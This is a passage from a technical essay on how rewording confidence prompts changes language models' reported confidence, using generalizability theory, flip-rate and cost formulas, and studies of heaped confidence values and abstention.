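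For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.548 with the plain prompt and 0.620 with the audit prompt. The token score, which needs no additional call, had an AUROC of 0.611. The extra confidence question therefore appeared slightly better than the token score with the audit prompt but clearly worse with the plain prompt. Phalod gives bootstrap intervals for the difference between P(True) and the token score, but these don't directly test the difference between the two prompts.

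AUROC has the opposite limitation to the standard deviation. It doesn't change when a shift in confidence leaves the order of the answers intact, even if many answers cross a threshold. For AUROC to change by 0.072, at least 7.2% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer must have changed their relative position, and a general tendency to report lower numbers under one of the prompts can't produce that.

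The wording mattered less in some other cases. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the plain prompt gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the token score. Both prompts gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a slightly larger model trained on the output of a reasoning model, a lower AUROC than its token score did. The choice of model and task could therefore matter more than the choice of prompt, at least for models this small.

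### Which disagreements are real

| Test | What changed | What stayed fixed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, main test | Request for the answer, 10 versions | Meaning of the answer, confidence question | Mean standard deviation | 0.014 |
| Xia and colleagues, appendix | Confidence question, 7 versions, including new scales and labels | Request for the answer | Mean standard deviation | 0.087 |
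| Meyer and colleagues | Confidence question, 2 new versions | Recorded answer | Mean absolute shift; flips at 0.8 | 0.043–0.084; 4–9% |
| Phalod | True-or-false question, 2 versions | Chosen option | AUROC (Qwen-1.5B, TruthfulQA) | 0.548 and 0.620 |
| *Look It Up* | Request for confidence, 2 versions | The 100 questions | Correlation | 0.84–0.88 |

The findings of stability don't contradict the flips that Meyer and colleagues observed. Xia and colleagues didn't change the confidence question in their main test, and *Look It Up* reports correlations, which don't measure how often flips occur.

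Xia and colleagues and Meyer and colleagues, who both used TriviaQA, may disagree about the size of the effect, but much of the gap between their results comes from how they measured it. Xia and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.079 across seven prompts. Meyer and colleagues measured shifts between two scores, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.021 to 0.042 because the standard deviation of two scores is half the distance between them. A standard deviation calculated from two scores tends to be smaller than one from seven, even if the scores are equally variable. If the scores were normally distributed, 0.079 across seven prompts would correspond to an average shift of about 0.10 between any two of them (own arithmetic). This is only a rough guide because real scores cluster at a few values, but 0.10 is not far above the 0.084 that Meyer and colleagues found for DeepSeek's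 paraphrase.

The remaining difference could come from the word labels and scales or from the models. Xia and colleagues report that confidence was steadier in larger models and that those with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble, so recent commercial models might do better still. But the two papers used different confidence questions, and neither tested the same set on both old and new models. Running each of the seven questions from the appendix more than once on a current model would cost little and would help considerably to separate the two explanations.

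It is also unclear whether a written number or a token probability is steadier when the confidence question is reworded. In the current version of their paper, Xia and colleagues found written numbers steadier than P(True), with robustness of 0.98 to 0.99 against 0.92 to 0.97. In one extreme case, Qwen-14B's correct answer "the anode", P(True) was 1.00 after five versions of the request for the answer and 0.00 after the other five, while the written number was 0.95 every time. But these tests reworded the request for the answer, not the confidence question. The appendix changes the confidence question only for written numbers, and Phalod changes the true-or-false question only for token probabilities, so developers have no direct comparison of the two.

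## How score shifts become flipped decisions

Rewording a confidence question could shift the mean score by 0.05 in two systems, yet change no decisions in one and hundreds in the other. The number of changed decisions depends on how many scores started close to the threshold and whether all the scores moved by about the same amount.

### Four parts of a reported score

Suppose a developer asks about every recorded answer with several confidence questions and sends each question more than once. One can write the confidence for answer $a$ under prompt $p$ on repeat $r$ as a sum:

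$$X_{apr} = \mu + A_a + P_p + (AP)_{ap} + E_{apr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores. The answer effect $A_a$ is how far answer $a$'s average score across all wordings is above or below $\mu$. The prompt effect $P_p$ raises or lowers every score under prompt $p$ by the same amount. The interaction $(AP)_{ap}$ is an additional shift specific to one answer under one prompt. For example, a wording might lower confidence in dates but not in names. The term $E_{apr}$ is random variation between identical requests.

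The statistical model comes from generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) explains it with essay scores, which depend on the topic and the grader as well as the student. Here, recorded answers take the place of students, and confidence questions replace topics.

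In this invented example, a developer sends two wordings twice each for four answers:

| Answer | Wording 1, sent twice | Wording 2, sent twice | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.08 |

Scores from identical requests differ by 0.02. Wording 2 lowers scores by 0.06 on average, but the drop ranges from 0 to 0.12 depending on the answer, which is the interaction between wording and answer.

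At a threshold of 0.8, the rule accepts A and B under wording 1 but only A under wording 2. The developer might try to offset the average drop of 0.06 by lowering the threshold to 0.74 for wording 2. This would restore the original decisions if every score had fallen by 0.06, but here the rule accepts A and C and still rejects B, so two decisions flip instead of one. No other threshold restores the original decisions, because C scores higher than B under wording 2, and any threshold low enough to accept B also accepts C.

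Automated essay grading shows the same limit. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each. Differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, the interaction between model and essay for 14.3%, and variation between repeats for 7.8%. At a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all essays passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite model, and 1% did the reverse. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average severity from 100 human-scored essays and corrected for it. The two rates became 10% and 16%, so the model and the human graders still disagreed on 26% of the essays. A correction that also rescaled the scores gave the same two rates. Some of the remaining disagreements may be due to human error, since the reference scores came from practice websites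 and are not error-free.

### What each design can separate

A developer who uses only one wording can't see the prompt effect, because it is the same for every answer. The developer can't see the interaction either, because any extra confidence that the wording produces for B looks like a property of B. Repeating the request reveals only the random variation. Meyer and colleagues used several wordings but sent each one only once. Their design shows the average difference between wordings, but not whether an individual answer's departure from the average is an interaction or chance. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, likewise has only one score per combination of conditions, so it treats its highest-order interaction as part of the residual error.

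With several wordings and repeated requests, the developer can estimate each part separately. The usual method starts from mean squares. A mean square is the variance of a set of averages multiplied by the number of scores behind each average. In the example, the four answer averages have a variance of 0.0205 and each comes from four scores, so the mean square for answers is 0.0821. This value also contains some interaction and random variation, which one subtracts before dividing by four again:

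| Source | Mean square | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.0821 | (0.0821 − 0.0027) / 4 = 0.0199 | 0.141 |
| Prompt | 0.0144 | (0.0144 − 0.0027) / 8 = 0.0015 | 0.038 |
| Answer by prompt | 0.0027 | (0.0027 − 0.0002) / 2 = 0.0012 | 0.035 |
| Random variation | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

Xia and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.087 across seven confidence questions. This figure combines the last three rows, so it doesn't show how much of the variation a developer could remove by moving the threshold.

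### Repeatability of an average over several prompts

Suppose the developer uses $k$ confidence questions, sends each one $n$ times and averages the scores. Brennan's index of dependability, written here for this design, gives the share of variance in the averages that comes from the answers:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_{AP}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_E^2}{kn}}$$

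A coefficient of 1 means that each answer's average would stay the same with another set of $k$ equivalent prompts. In the example, a single request has a coefficient of 0.87. Repeating the same wording can raise it only to 0.88, because $n$ divides only the random variation, which was already small. Asking once with each of two wordings raises it to 0.93, and five wordings would raise it to 0.97.

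The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample from those the developer might have used. If the developer will only use one wording, the interaction counts as a stable part of what that wording measures instead of as error, and the coefficient for a single request becomes $(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_{AP}^2)/(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_{AP}^2 + \sigma_E^2)$, or 0.99. The same 16 scores therefore give a coefficient of 0.87 if the wording may change and 0.99 if it is fixed.

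A prompt effect that shifts every score equally doesn't matter to a system that only ranks answers, such as one that sends the least confident tenth to a human. Brennan's generalizability coefficient leaves out $\sigma_P^2$ for such uses, and the single-request value in the example becomes 0.93. This coefficient is approximately the expected correlation between scores from two wordings, so the correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 in *Look It Up* are rough estimates of it. They imply that interaction and random variation together had 14% to 19% as much variance as the answers themselves (own arithmetic).

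Brennan advises reporting error variances next to such coefficients, because a coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ. If the standard deviation of the four answers were 0.070 instead of 0.141, the coefficient for a single request would fall from 0.87 to 0.63 with the same errors. The standard deviation of the error, 0.054 in both cases, is more useful for a threshold rule.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) warns that $\Phi(\lambda)$, a version of the coefficient designed for cut-offs, is a ratio of squared distances from the cut-off, though it can be mistaken for the share of correct decisions. In Zhu's data, a model that graded short answers made the right pass-or-fail decision 92.8% of the time at one pass mark, yet $\Phi(\lambda)$ was 0.60. It was even lower, at 0.54, for error-free grades.

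Two or three wordings are also too few for a precise estimate. Zhu simulated 200 studies in which a model scored 210 responses under three wordings. The simulated model always gave a response the same score when the wording was repeated, so repeating a single wording would have produced a perfect coefficient. With three wordings, the estimated variance of the prompt effect averaged 0.177, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183. The middle 90% of the coefficients ran from 0.67 to 0.99. Adding more responses wouldn't have helped much, because each study would still have had only three wordings from which to estimate how much wordings differ.

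Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reached a similar conclusion about a different measurement. He scored how well the internal activity of four models distinguished tests from ordinary use, and found that the score depended heavily on the combination of model and prompt. The generalizability coefficient would have reached only 0.02 with unlimited test items, compared with 0.54 with unlimited prompts.

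### How much identical requests vary

Few studies have repeated the same confidence question about the same recorded answer. The closest are Li and colleagues, who called Jev repeatedly, and Xia and colleagues, who kept the confidence question the same in their main test. Both found little variation, but neither tested written numbers under ordinary sampling.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which models answered the same 10,000 problems six times, with identical prompts, and stated their confidence each time. GPT-3.5 was either right all six times or wrong all six times on 87.6% of the problems, and GPT-4o on 92.3%. But because the models produced a new answer each time, a change in confidence could reflect a different answer rather than a new judgment of the old one.

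There is more evidence on ratings other than confidence. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) had five models rate texts, for example by saying whether a reply in a conversation was understandable. At a temperature near zero, agreement across five identical runs was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across five different wordings at that temperature, agreement averaged only 0.40. Raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered agreement across identical runs about as much, to 0.39.

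If confidence reports vary like these ratings, ordinary sampling could cause as many changes as rewording does and could account for many of Sonnet's flips in the experiment by Meyer and colleagues. This is only an analogy, because yes-or-no verdicts and five-point ratings may vary more or less than percentages do.

Agreement across wordings also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For Kimi-K2.5, it was 0.90 when the model judged whether answers followed from the evidence given, as high as the agreement between identical runs, but 0.15 when it judged whether a reply was understandable. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the wordings mean, since people who compared them rated their equivalence at only 76 out of 100.

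Two other studies found that responses varied substantially without any rewording. *Rating Roulette* (2025) asked three models to judge the same MT-Bench cases three times with identical prompts. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models three questionnaire items about themselves twice with identical prompts, and the two responses matched in 70.5% of the valid pairs.

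A developer who runs such a test should make sure that each request produces a new reply. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that some services store a reply and return it when they receive the same request again. The random variation would then appear to be zero.

### From the size of a shift to the number of flips

Suppose an answer scores $X$ under the old question and $X + D$ under the new one. The decision flips if only one of these scores reaches the threshold $t$. With a threshold of 0.8, if the new question lowers every score by 0.05, answers with old scores from 0.80 up to, but not including, 0.85 flip. If it raises every score by 0.05, answers with old scores from 0.75 up to, but not including, 0.80 flip. In both cases, the range of old scores that flip is next to the threshold and as wide as the shift.

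If scores are spread smoothly around the threshold, the share of answers in that band is roughly its width times $f(t)$, the density of scores at the threshold. A density of 1 means that about 10% of answers fall in a band 0.1 wide. If the shifts are small and don't depend on the old scores, averaging over them gives

$$\text{flip rate} \approx f(t)\,\mathbb{E}|D|$$

In words, the flip rate is about the density of scores at the threshold times the mean absolute shift.

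The formula can also be used to estimate flip rates from the variances above. For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute difference between two scores is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the difference. With the variances from the four-answer example, the mean shift is 0.061 between two randomly chosen wordings and 0.016 between two identical requests. At a density of 1.5, the expected flip rates are about 9% between wordings and 2.4% between identical requests. Repeating the same request therefore produces about a quarter as many flips as changing the wording, which a developer would miss by measuring only the flips between wordings.

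In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, the flip rate divided by the mean shift is 1.08 and 0.94 for DeepSeek's two comparisons and 0.76 and 0.92 for Sonnet's. If the formula holds, these ratios estimate the density of scores at 0.8. Each model's two ratios should then be equal, because both comparisons start from the same scores, and they are fairly close.

This is a weak test, though, because each comparison had only four to nine flips. Counts that small are uncertain enough that any density between about 0.6 and 1.9 would fit. A real check would need the share of scores near 0.8, which the paper doesn't report. The shifts also weren't all small, since answers that moved by 0.2 or more account for at least about a fifth of the total movement in every comparison (own arithmetic).

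### Where the formula fails

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.80 for every answer, and a rule accepts answers that score at least 0.80. A new wording that lowers every score by 0.01 flips every decision from accept to reject. If the model instead reports 0.95 for every answer, a wording that lowers every score by 0.10, ten times as much, flips no decisions.

These extremes matter because models tend to report a few round numbers. When many answers share one score, the distribution has a spike there, and the number of flips depends on whether the shift moves that spike across the threshold. The direction of the shift also matters for a spike at exactly 0.80, since moving it up by 0.01 would change no decisions.

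The formula also fails when the size of a shift depends on the old score. Suppose 1,000 answers have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a density of 2, and 200 of those scores fall by 0.25. The mean absolute shift is 0.05, so the formula predicts 100 flips. If the 200 scores are the ones above 0.9, they all fall below the 0.8 cutoff and 200 decisions flip. If they are the ones below 0.6, no decisions flip, because the rule had already rejected those answers. A histogram of the old scores and an average shift are therefore not enough to predict the number of flips, and the developer has to compare the decisions answer by answer.

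Nor is it enough to monitor the acceptance rate. Suppose a rule accepts 700 of 1,000 answers under either wording, but 50 of the answers accepted under the old wording are rejected under the new one, while 50 others go the opposite way. The acceptance rate is 70% both times, yet one answer in ten has flipped. In general, under the same assumptions as before,

$$\text{change in acceptance rate} \approx f(t)\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

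Score increases and decreases cancel out in the acceptance rate, which depends on the average signed shift, but both add to the flip rate, which depends on the average size of the shifts. Adjusting the threshold to keep the acceptance rate constant corrects for a wording that shifts every score by the same amount, but any number of decisions can still flip in opposite directions. In the four-answer example, the adjusted rule accepted two answers under each wording, but the pairs differed.

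### What a flip costs

Arguably, most of these flips hardly matter. Small shifts only flip answers that score near the threshold, and if the threshold is well chosen, accepting and rejecting those answers are about equally good.

To see how far this is true, suppose the system gains 1 point when it accepts a correct answer, loses $c$ points when it accepts a wrong one and gets 0 when it passes. An answer that is correct with probability $p$ is then worth

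$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

points on average if the system accepts it. This is positive when $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$, so that is the best threshold $t$. The value of accepting is also equal to $(1+c)(p-t)$, which means that a wrong decision costs

$$(1+c)\,|p - t|$$

With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8 and a wrong decision costs five times the distance between the true probability and 0.8:

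| True probability | Value of accepting | Better decision | Cost of the other decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.50 | Reject | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | Reject | 0.25 |
| 0.79 | −0.05 | Reject | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | Either | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | Accept | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | Accept | 0.75 |

This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it with a penalty of 1 for an error and, in its example, 0.2 for a rejection, which again gives a threshold of 0.8. The decision depends only on whether the confidence is above or below the threshold, so it is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. Researchers have also used point values like these with language models. In one experiment in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in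 Large Language Models* (2026), the penalty for a wrong answer was 2, which puts the threshold at two-thirds. A wrong decision about whether to answer then loses, on average, three times the distance between the threshold and the probability that the answer is correct.

The objection is right when the old scores equal the true probabilities and the shifts are small. An answer that flips after a shift of 0.05 must have been within 0.05 of the threshold, so with a penalty of 4, the flip costs at most 0.25 points. The distances vary between 0 and 0.05, so the average cost is 0.125. Multiplying the average cost of a flip by the flip rate gives, for shifts that don't depend on the score,

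$$\text{loss per answer} \approx \frac{1+c}{2}\,f(t)\,\mathbb{E}[D^2]$$

At a density of 1, shifting the scores of 1,000 answers by 0.05 each flips about 50 decisions and loses a total of 6.25 points, compared with a loss of 5 points from replacing a single correct accepted answer with a wrong one.

But the loss grows with the square of the shift, so a few large shifts cause more loss than many small ones with the same mean. Suppose instead that 250 of the 1,000 answers fall by 0.2 and the rest stay the same. The mean absolute shift is still 0.05 and there are still about 50 flips, but the flipped answers are now 0.1 from the threshold on average. Each flip loses an average of 0.5 points, and the total loss is 25 points, four times as much as before. Meyer and colleagues found shifts of at least 0.2 in 4% to 9% of answers. Reporting the mean shift or the flip rate alone would hide this difference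 in loss.

Poor calibration is a bigger problem for the objection. The loss depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold, and the reported score may be a poor estimate of that probability. If only half of the answers with scores near 0.8 are correct, accepting one loses 1.5 points on average, even if its score moved only from 0.79 to 0.81. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores that are inexact because they are estimated.

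A flip can also be an improvement when scores are too low, as DeepSeek's were. If 95% of the answers scored just below 0.8 were correct, rejecting one would lose 0.75 points on average, and a new wording that raised its score above the threshold would gain them back. If equally many answers of the same quality flipped in the other direction, the gains and losses would cancel. Under either wording, the developer would still lose points by rejecting answers like these. Preventing flips would not recover those points, because the loss comes from a threshold that doesn't suit the scores.

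A fixed answer is either right or wrong, so its "true probability" here means the share of correct answers among those the system can't tell apart from it. If a score of 0.8 is calibrated and is the only information available, accepting and rejecting the answers in that group earn the same on average. A perfect check would accept only the 80% that are correct, gaining 0.8 points per answer. With a penalty of 4, this is the most a perfect check can add at any score. At a calibrated 0.95, it would add only 0.2 points, because accepting everything already earns 0.75 of the possible 0.95. Better evidence is therefore most useful for answers near the threshold, even though flipping those decisions loses little on average.

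## Numbers, word labels and the choice to pass

A developer can ask a model for its confidence as a number or as a phrase such as "fairly confident", or infer it from whether the model passes on a question when wrong answers carry a penalty. If the three formats measure the same judgment, they should at least rank a set of answers in roughly the same order.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg compared three formats for a confidence question in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They used five open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of 500 questions, three factual and three mathematical, which makes 15,000 reports per format. In Format A, the model had to give a whole number from 0 to 100. In Format B, it had to choose one of five labels, from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA". In Format C, it could answer or pass, and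 it scored 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong answer and 0 for passing.

The researchers committed in advance to a test. Each pair of formats had to reach a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, of at least 0.60. No pair came close:

| Formats compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

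### High numbers and frequent passes

With a penalty of 2 points, the break-even probability from the threshold formula given earlier is two-thirds. A model that reports 90% confidence should therefore answer, because its expected gain is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 points. The models reported 90% or higher 13,121 times (87% of all their numerical reports), but they passed on 26.8% of those questions, or about 3,500.

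These choices are inconsistent with maximizing points according to the models' reported confidence. The reported confidence seems to be a worse guide to correctness than the choice to answer or pass. On the 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their confidence measures, only 28% of the answers were correct. At that accuracy, answering loses 1.16 points per question on average (own arithmetic), so the models probably passed too rarely. Accepting every answer with a reported confidence of at least 0.8 would have let most of the errors through.

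### Why the correlations are so low

Some of the disagreement comes from ties. If nearly all numbers are 90 or higher, they contain little information about order, and a choice between answering and passing has only two values. If every report of 90 or higher had been the same number, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.50, which is below the target of 0.60 (own arithmetic). This limit is based on how often the models passed on those questions, and it assumes the best case, in which they also passed on every question with a lower number. Differences between 90, 95 and 100 could raise the limit somewhat.

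Ties pull a correlation toward zero but don't make it negative. If we again treat all the high reports as equal, a correlation of −0.069 would mean that the models passed on about 18% of the questions with lower numbers, compared with 27% of those with higher ones.

Pooling could explain the sign, because the 15,000 reports cover all the models and question sets together. If one model reported 80 every time and never passed, and another reported 95 every time and passed on half the questions, higher numbers would go with more passing in the pooled data, even though neither model's number was related to its choices. Pooling can also inflate a correlation. When Ghosh and colleagues compared written confidence with a signal from inside the models, the pooled correlation was 0.086, and it rose to 0.83 after they recalibrated the scores within each combination of model and question set. They attribute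 most of that rise to differences in difficulty. Separate correlations for each model and question set would be more informative, but the paper gives none for the three formats.

A more basic problem is that the paper does not report whether the answer stayed fixed. If Format C asked the model to answer again, the model may have chosen between passing and giving a different answer from the one it had rated at 95. The 3,500 passes are therefore not strictly flips, but they are still a reason not to use the number and the choice interchangeably.

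Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, provides an extreme example of what can go wrong when answers aren't held fixed across confidence formats. Seven small models, including two of the Qwen2.5 models, answered 524 trivia questions and reported their confidence in the same reply, once as a percentage and once with ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With percentages, the models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. With labels, five of the seven got fewer than 5% right. As printed, the label prompt includes an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" but no instruction to give an answer, so many models may have just picked a label. Whatever the cause, the two sets of confidence reports are not about comparable answers.

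The percentages in that experiment were also poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683 (0.5 is chance). On average, 91.7% of the percentages were 95 or higher, and two models never reported less than 50. So the ceiling effect that Ghosh and colleagues found also appears in small models from other families.

Even when the answer is fixed, a developer who uses word labels has to decide what probability each one stands for. A threshold of 0.8 rejects every answer labeled "fairly confident" if the label counts as 0.75, and accepts them all if it counts as 0.85. The Spearman correlation between labels and numbers is the same in both cases because the order of the labels doesn't change.

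### What makes a model pass

The comparison with Format C assumes that passing reveals how confident the model is, but a model may also pass because the prompt makes passing sound appropriate.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these influences by varying the stated threshold and the wording independently. The main test covered four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The prompt said that a pass would earn, for example, 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so the model should answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. Some prompts also included a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". These are the shares of 500 questions on which the models passed:

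| Stated threshold | 12 model versions | 12 versions, with "I abstain" line | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, with "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% | 10% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% | 53% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% | 54% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% | 59% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the average from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should make any model more cautious, lowered the average by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Qwen2.5-7B, which Ghosh and colleagues also tested, did pass slightly more often at stricter thresholds, but the wording had a much larger effect.

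Other rewordings also had large effects. With the threshold still at 0.75, the share of questions passed on was 35% with one paraphrase of the rule, 10% with another, and 24% with a version that used point penalties, the closest to Format C. If the Qwen models react similarly, another wording of Format C could have produced a figure very different from 26.8%.

If a model considers nearly all its answers less than 50% likely to be right, it should pass on nearly everything at every threshold. Moon accepts that this could account for most of the flat results with the "I abstain" line. Low confidence can't explain why some models answered questions at a strict threshold after passing on them at a more lenient one. Decisions were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and on 40% in the worst case.

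Moon also gave the model a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so the model did not have to judge its own confidence. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 0.8, it should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if the threshold is 0.9. On a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but stricter thresholds still had little effect on how often they abstained on real questions.

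These results may not apply to the strongest current models. Moon cites a test of four frontier models by Kalai and colleagues, who proposed this kind of stated rule. The models did pass more often at higher thresholds, but they still answered too often, since each would have scored better at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 by always passing.

A model's choice to pass does have something to do with its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests this with a better design. Four models saw their own recorded answer in a separate call and rated it with one of ten labels. The labels and confidence calculated from token probabilities each helped predict whether a model would pass, even after controlling for the other measure and the difficulty of the question. The token-based measure predicted accuracy better. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks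 Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) also uses a two-stage test of abstention and reaches the conclusion in its title. If this is right, a model's reported confidence and its choices could agree well while both are poor guides to whether the answer is correct.

The relation was much weaker in Moon's models. They answered only 6.2 percentage points more often when their written confidence was above the stated threshold than when it was below. With a simpler automatic grader, which counted a pass only if the model declared it in the first sentence, the difference was −3.2 points. So the low correlations aren't limited to the Qwen2.5 family or the Format C prompt. I would treat passing as a separate behavior that depends partly on confidence, not as a check on whether the reported confidence is accurate.

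### A few favorite numbers

Heaping also occurs in larger models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, school math and common misconceptions, and to give their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The last column of the table shows how often answers with the most common confidence score were correct.

| Model | Most common report | Share of reports | Share of top three values | Accuracy at the most common report |
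|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% |

Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Llama 4 Maverick reported a confidence of exactly 90 for more than a third of its answers. A rule that accepts answers "at 90 or above" would accept all of these, while one that accepts answers "above 90" would reject them. A programmer could switch from one rule to the other by accident.

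### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then changed the range of numbers a model could report and converted the reports to a scale from 0 to 1. They judged each range mainly by meta-d′ ("meta d-prime"), which psychologists use to measure how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

Suppose a report counts as high if it exceeds 0.9. Let $H$ be the share of correct answers with a high report and $F$ the share of wrong answers with one. The formula that Dai and Wang give is

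$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones have high reports, the positions are 1.28 and 0, and meta-d′ is 1.28. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is 0 and the reports carry no information at that cut-off. (Psychologists usually obtain meta-d′ by fitting a model to people's answers and confidence ratings together, so these values aren't directly comparable with theirs.)

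| Model | 0–100 | 0–20 | 60–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.38 | 1.71 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

Every model did slightly better with 0–20 than with 0–100. The coarser scale also led to more varied reports. On the general knowledge questions, the entropy of GPT-5.2's reports rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. But when Dai and Wang compared 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100, every model had its lowest meta-d′ with 0–5.

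On the 60–100 scale, where 60 means no confidence at all, every model did much worse. The models kept reporting numbers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. A report of 90 now means (90 − 60)/40, or 0.75, so if a model keeps writing 90, its report falls below a threshold of 0.8 even though its judgment of the answer hasn't changed. The same effect may exaggerate the drop in meta-d′, because a report of 95 counts as high on the usual scale but converts to 0.875 on the compressed one, below the 0.9 cut-off. Raising the lower end to only 20 made no significant difference.

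With the irregular range 0–73 and two similar ranges, 69% to 83% of reports were still multiples of five. With 3–38, between 9% and 21% of reports were well outside the permitted range. A system that receives "95" on a scale ending at 38 can't convert it to a meaningful probability.

The benefit of the 0–20 scale needs confirmation. Models gave the answer and confidence in the same reply, so the scale may have changed some answers, although average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. More seriously, some of the published figures contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 almost as often for its wrong answers as for its correct ones. Those ties alone would limit its AUROC to about 0.65, but the paper reports 0.79, and Qwen3-30B's figures show a similar but smaller discrepancy (own arithmetic from the results for each question set). The claim that reports bunch at a few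 round values doesn't depend on those figures and agrees with the other studies here. The gains from the 0–20 scale are only 0.03 to 0.12, so I wouldn't change a working system because of them.

### Few usable thresholds

Heaping, the clustering of confidence reports on a few values, limits what a developer can do with a threshold even if the wording of the confidence question never changes. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and report its confidence. The model used only eight values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%.

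Eight values allow only a few distinct thresholds. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the labels, and 97.9% of the accepted labels were correct. The next stricter one rejected 39.7%, and 98.7% of those accepted were correct. A developer who needed 98% accuracy would have to use the stricter threshold and reject another 16% of the labels.

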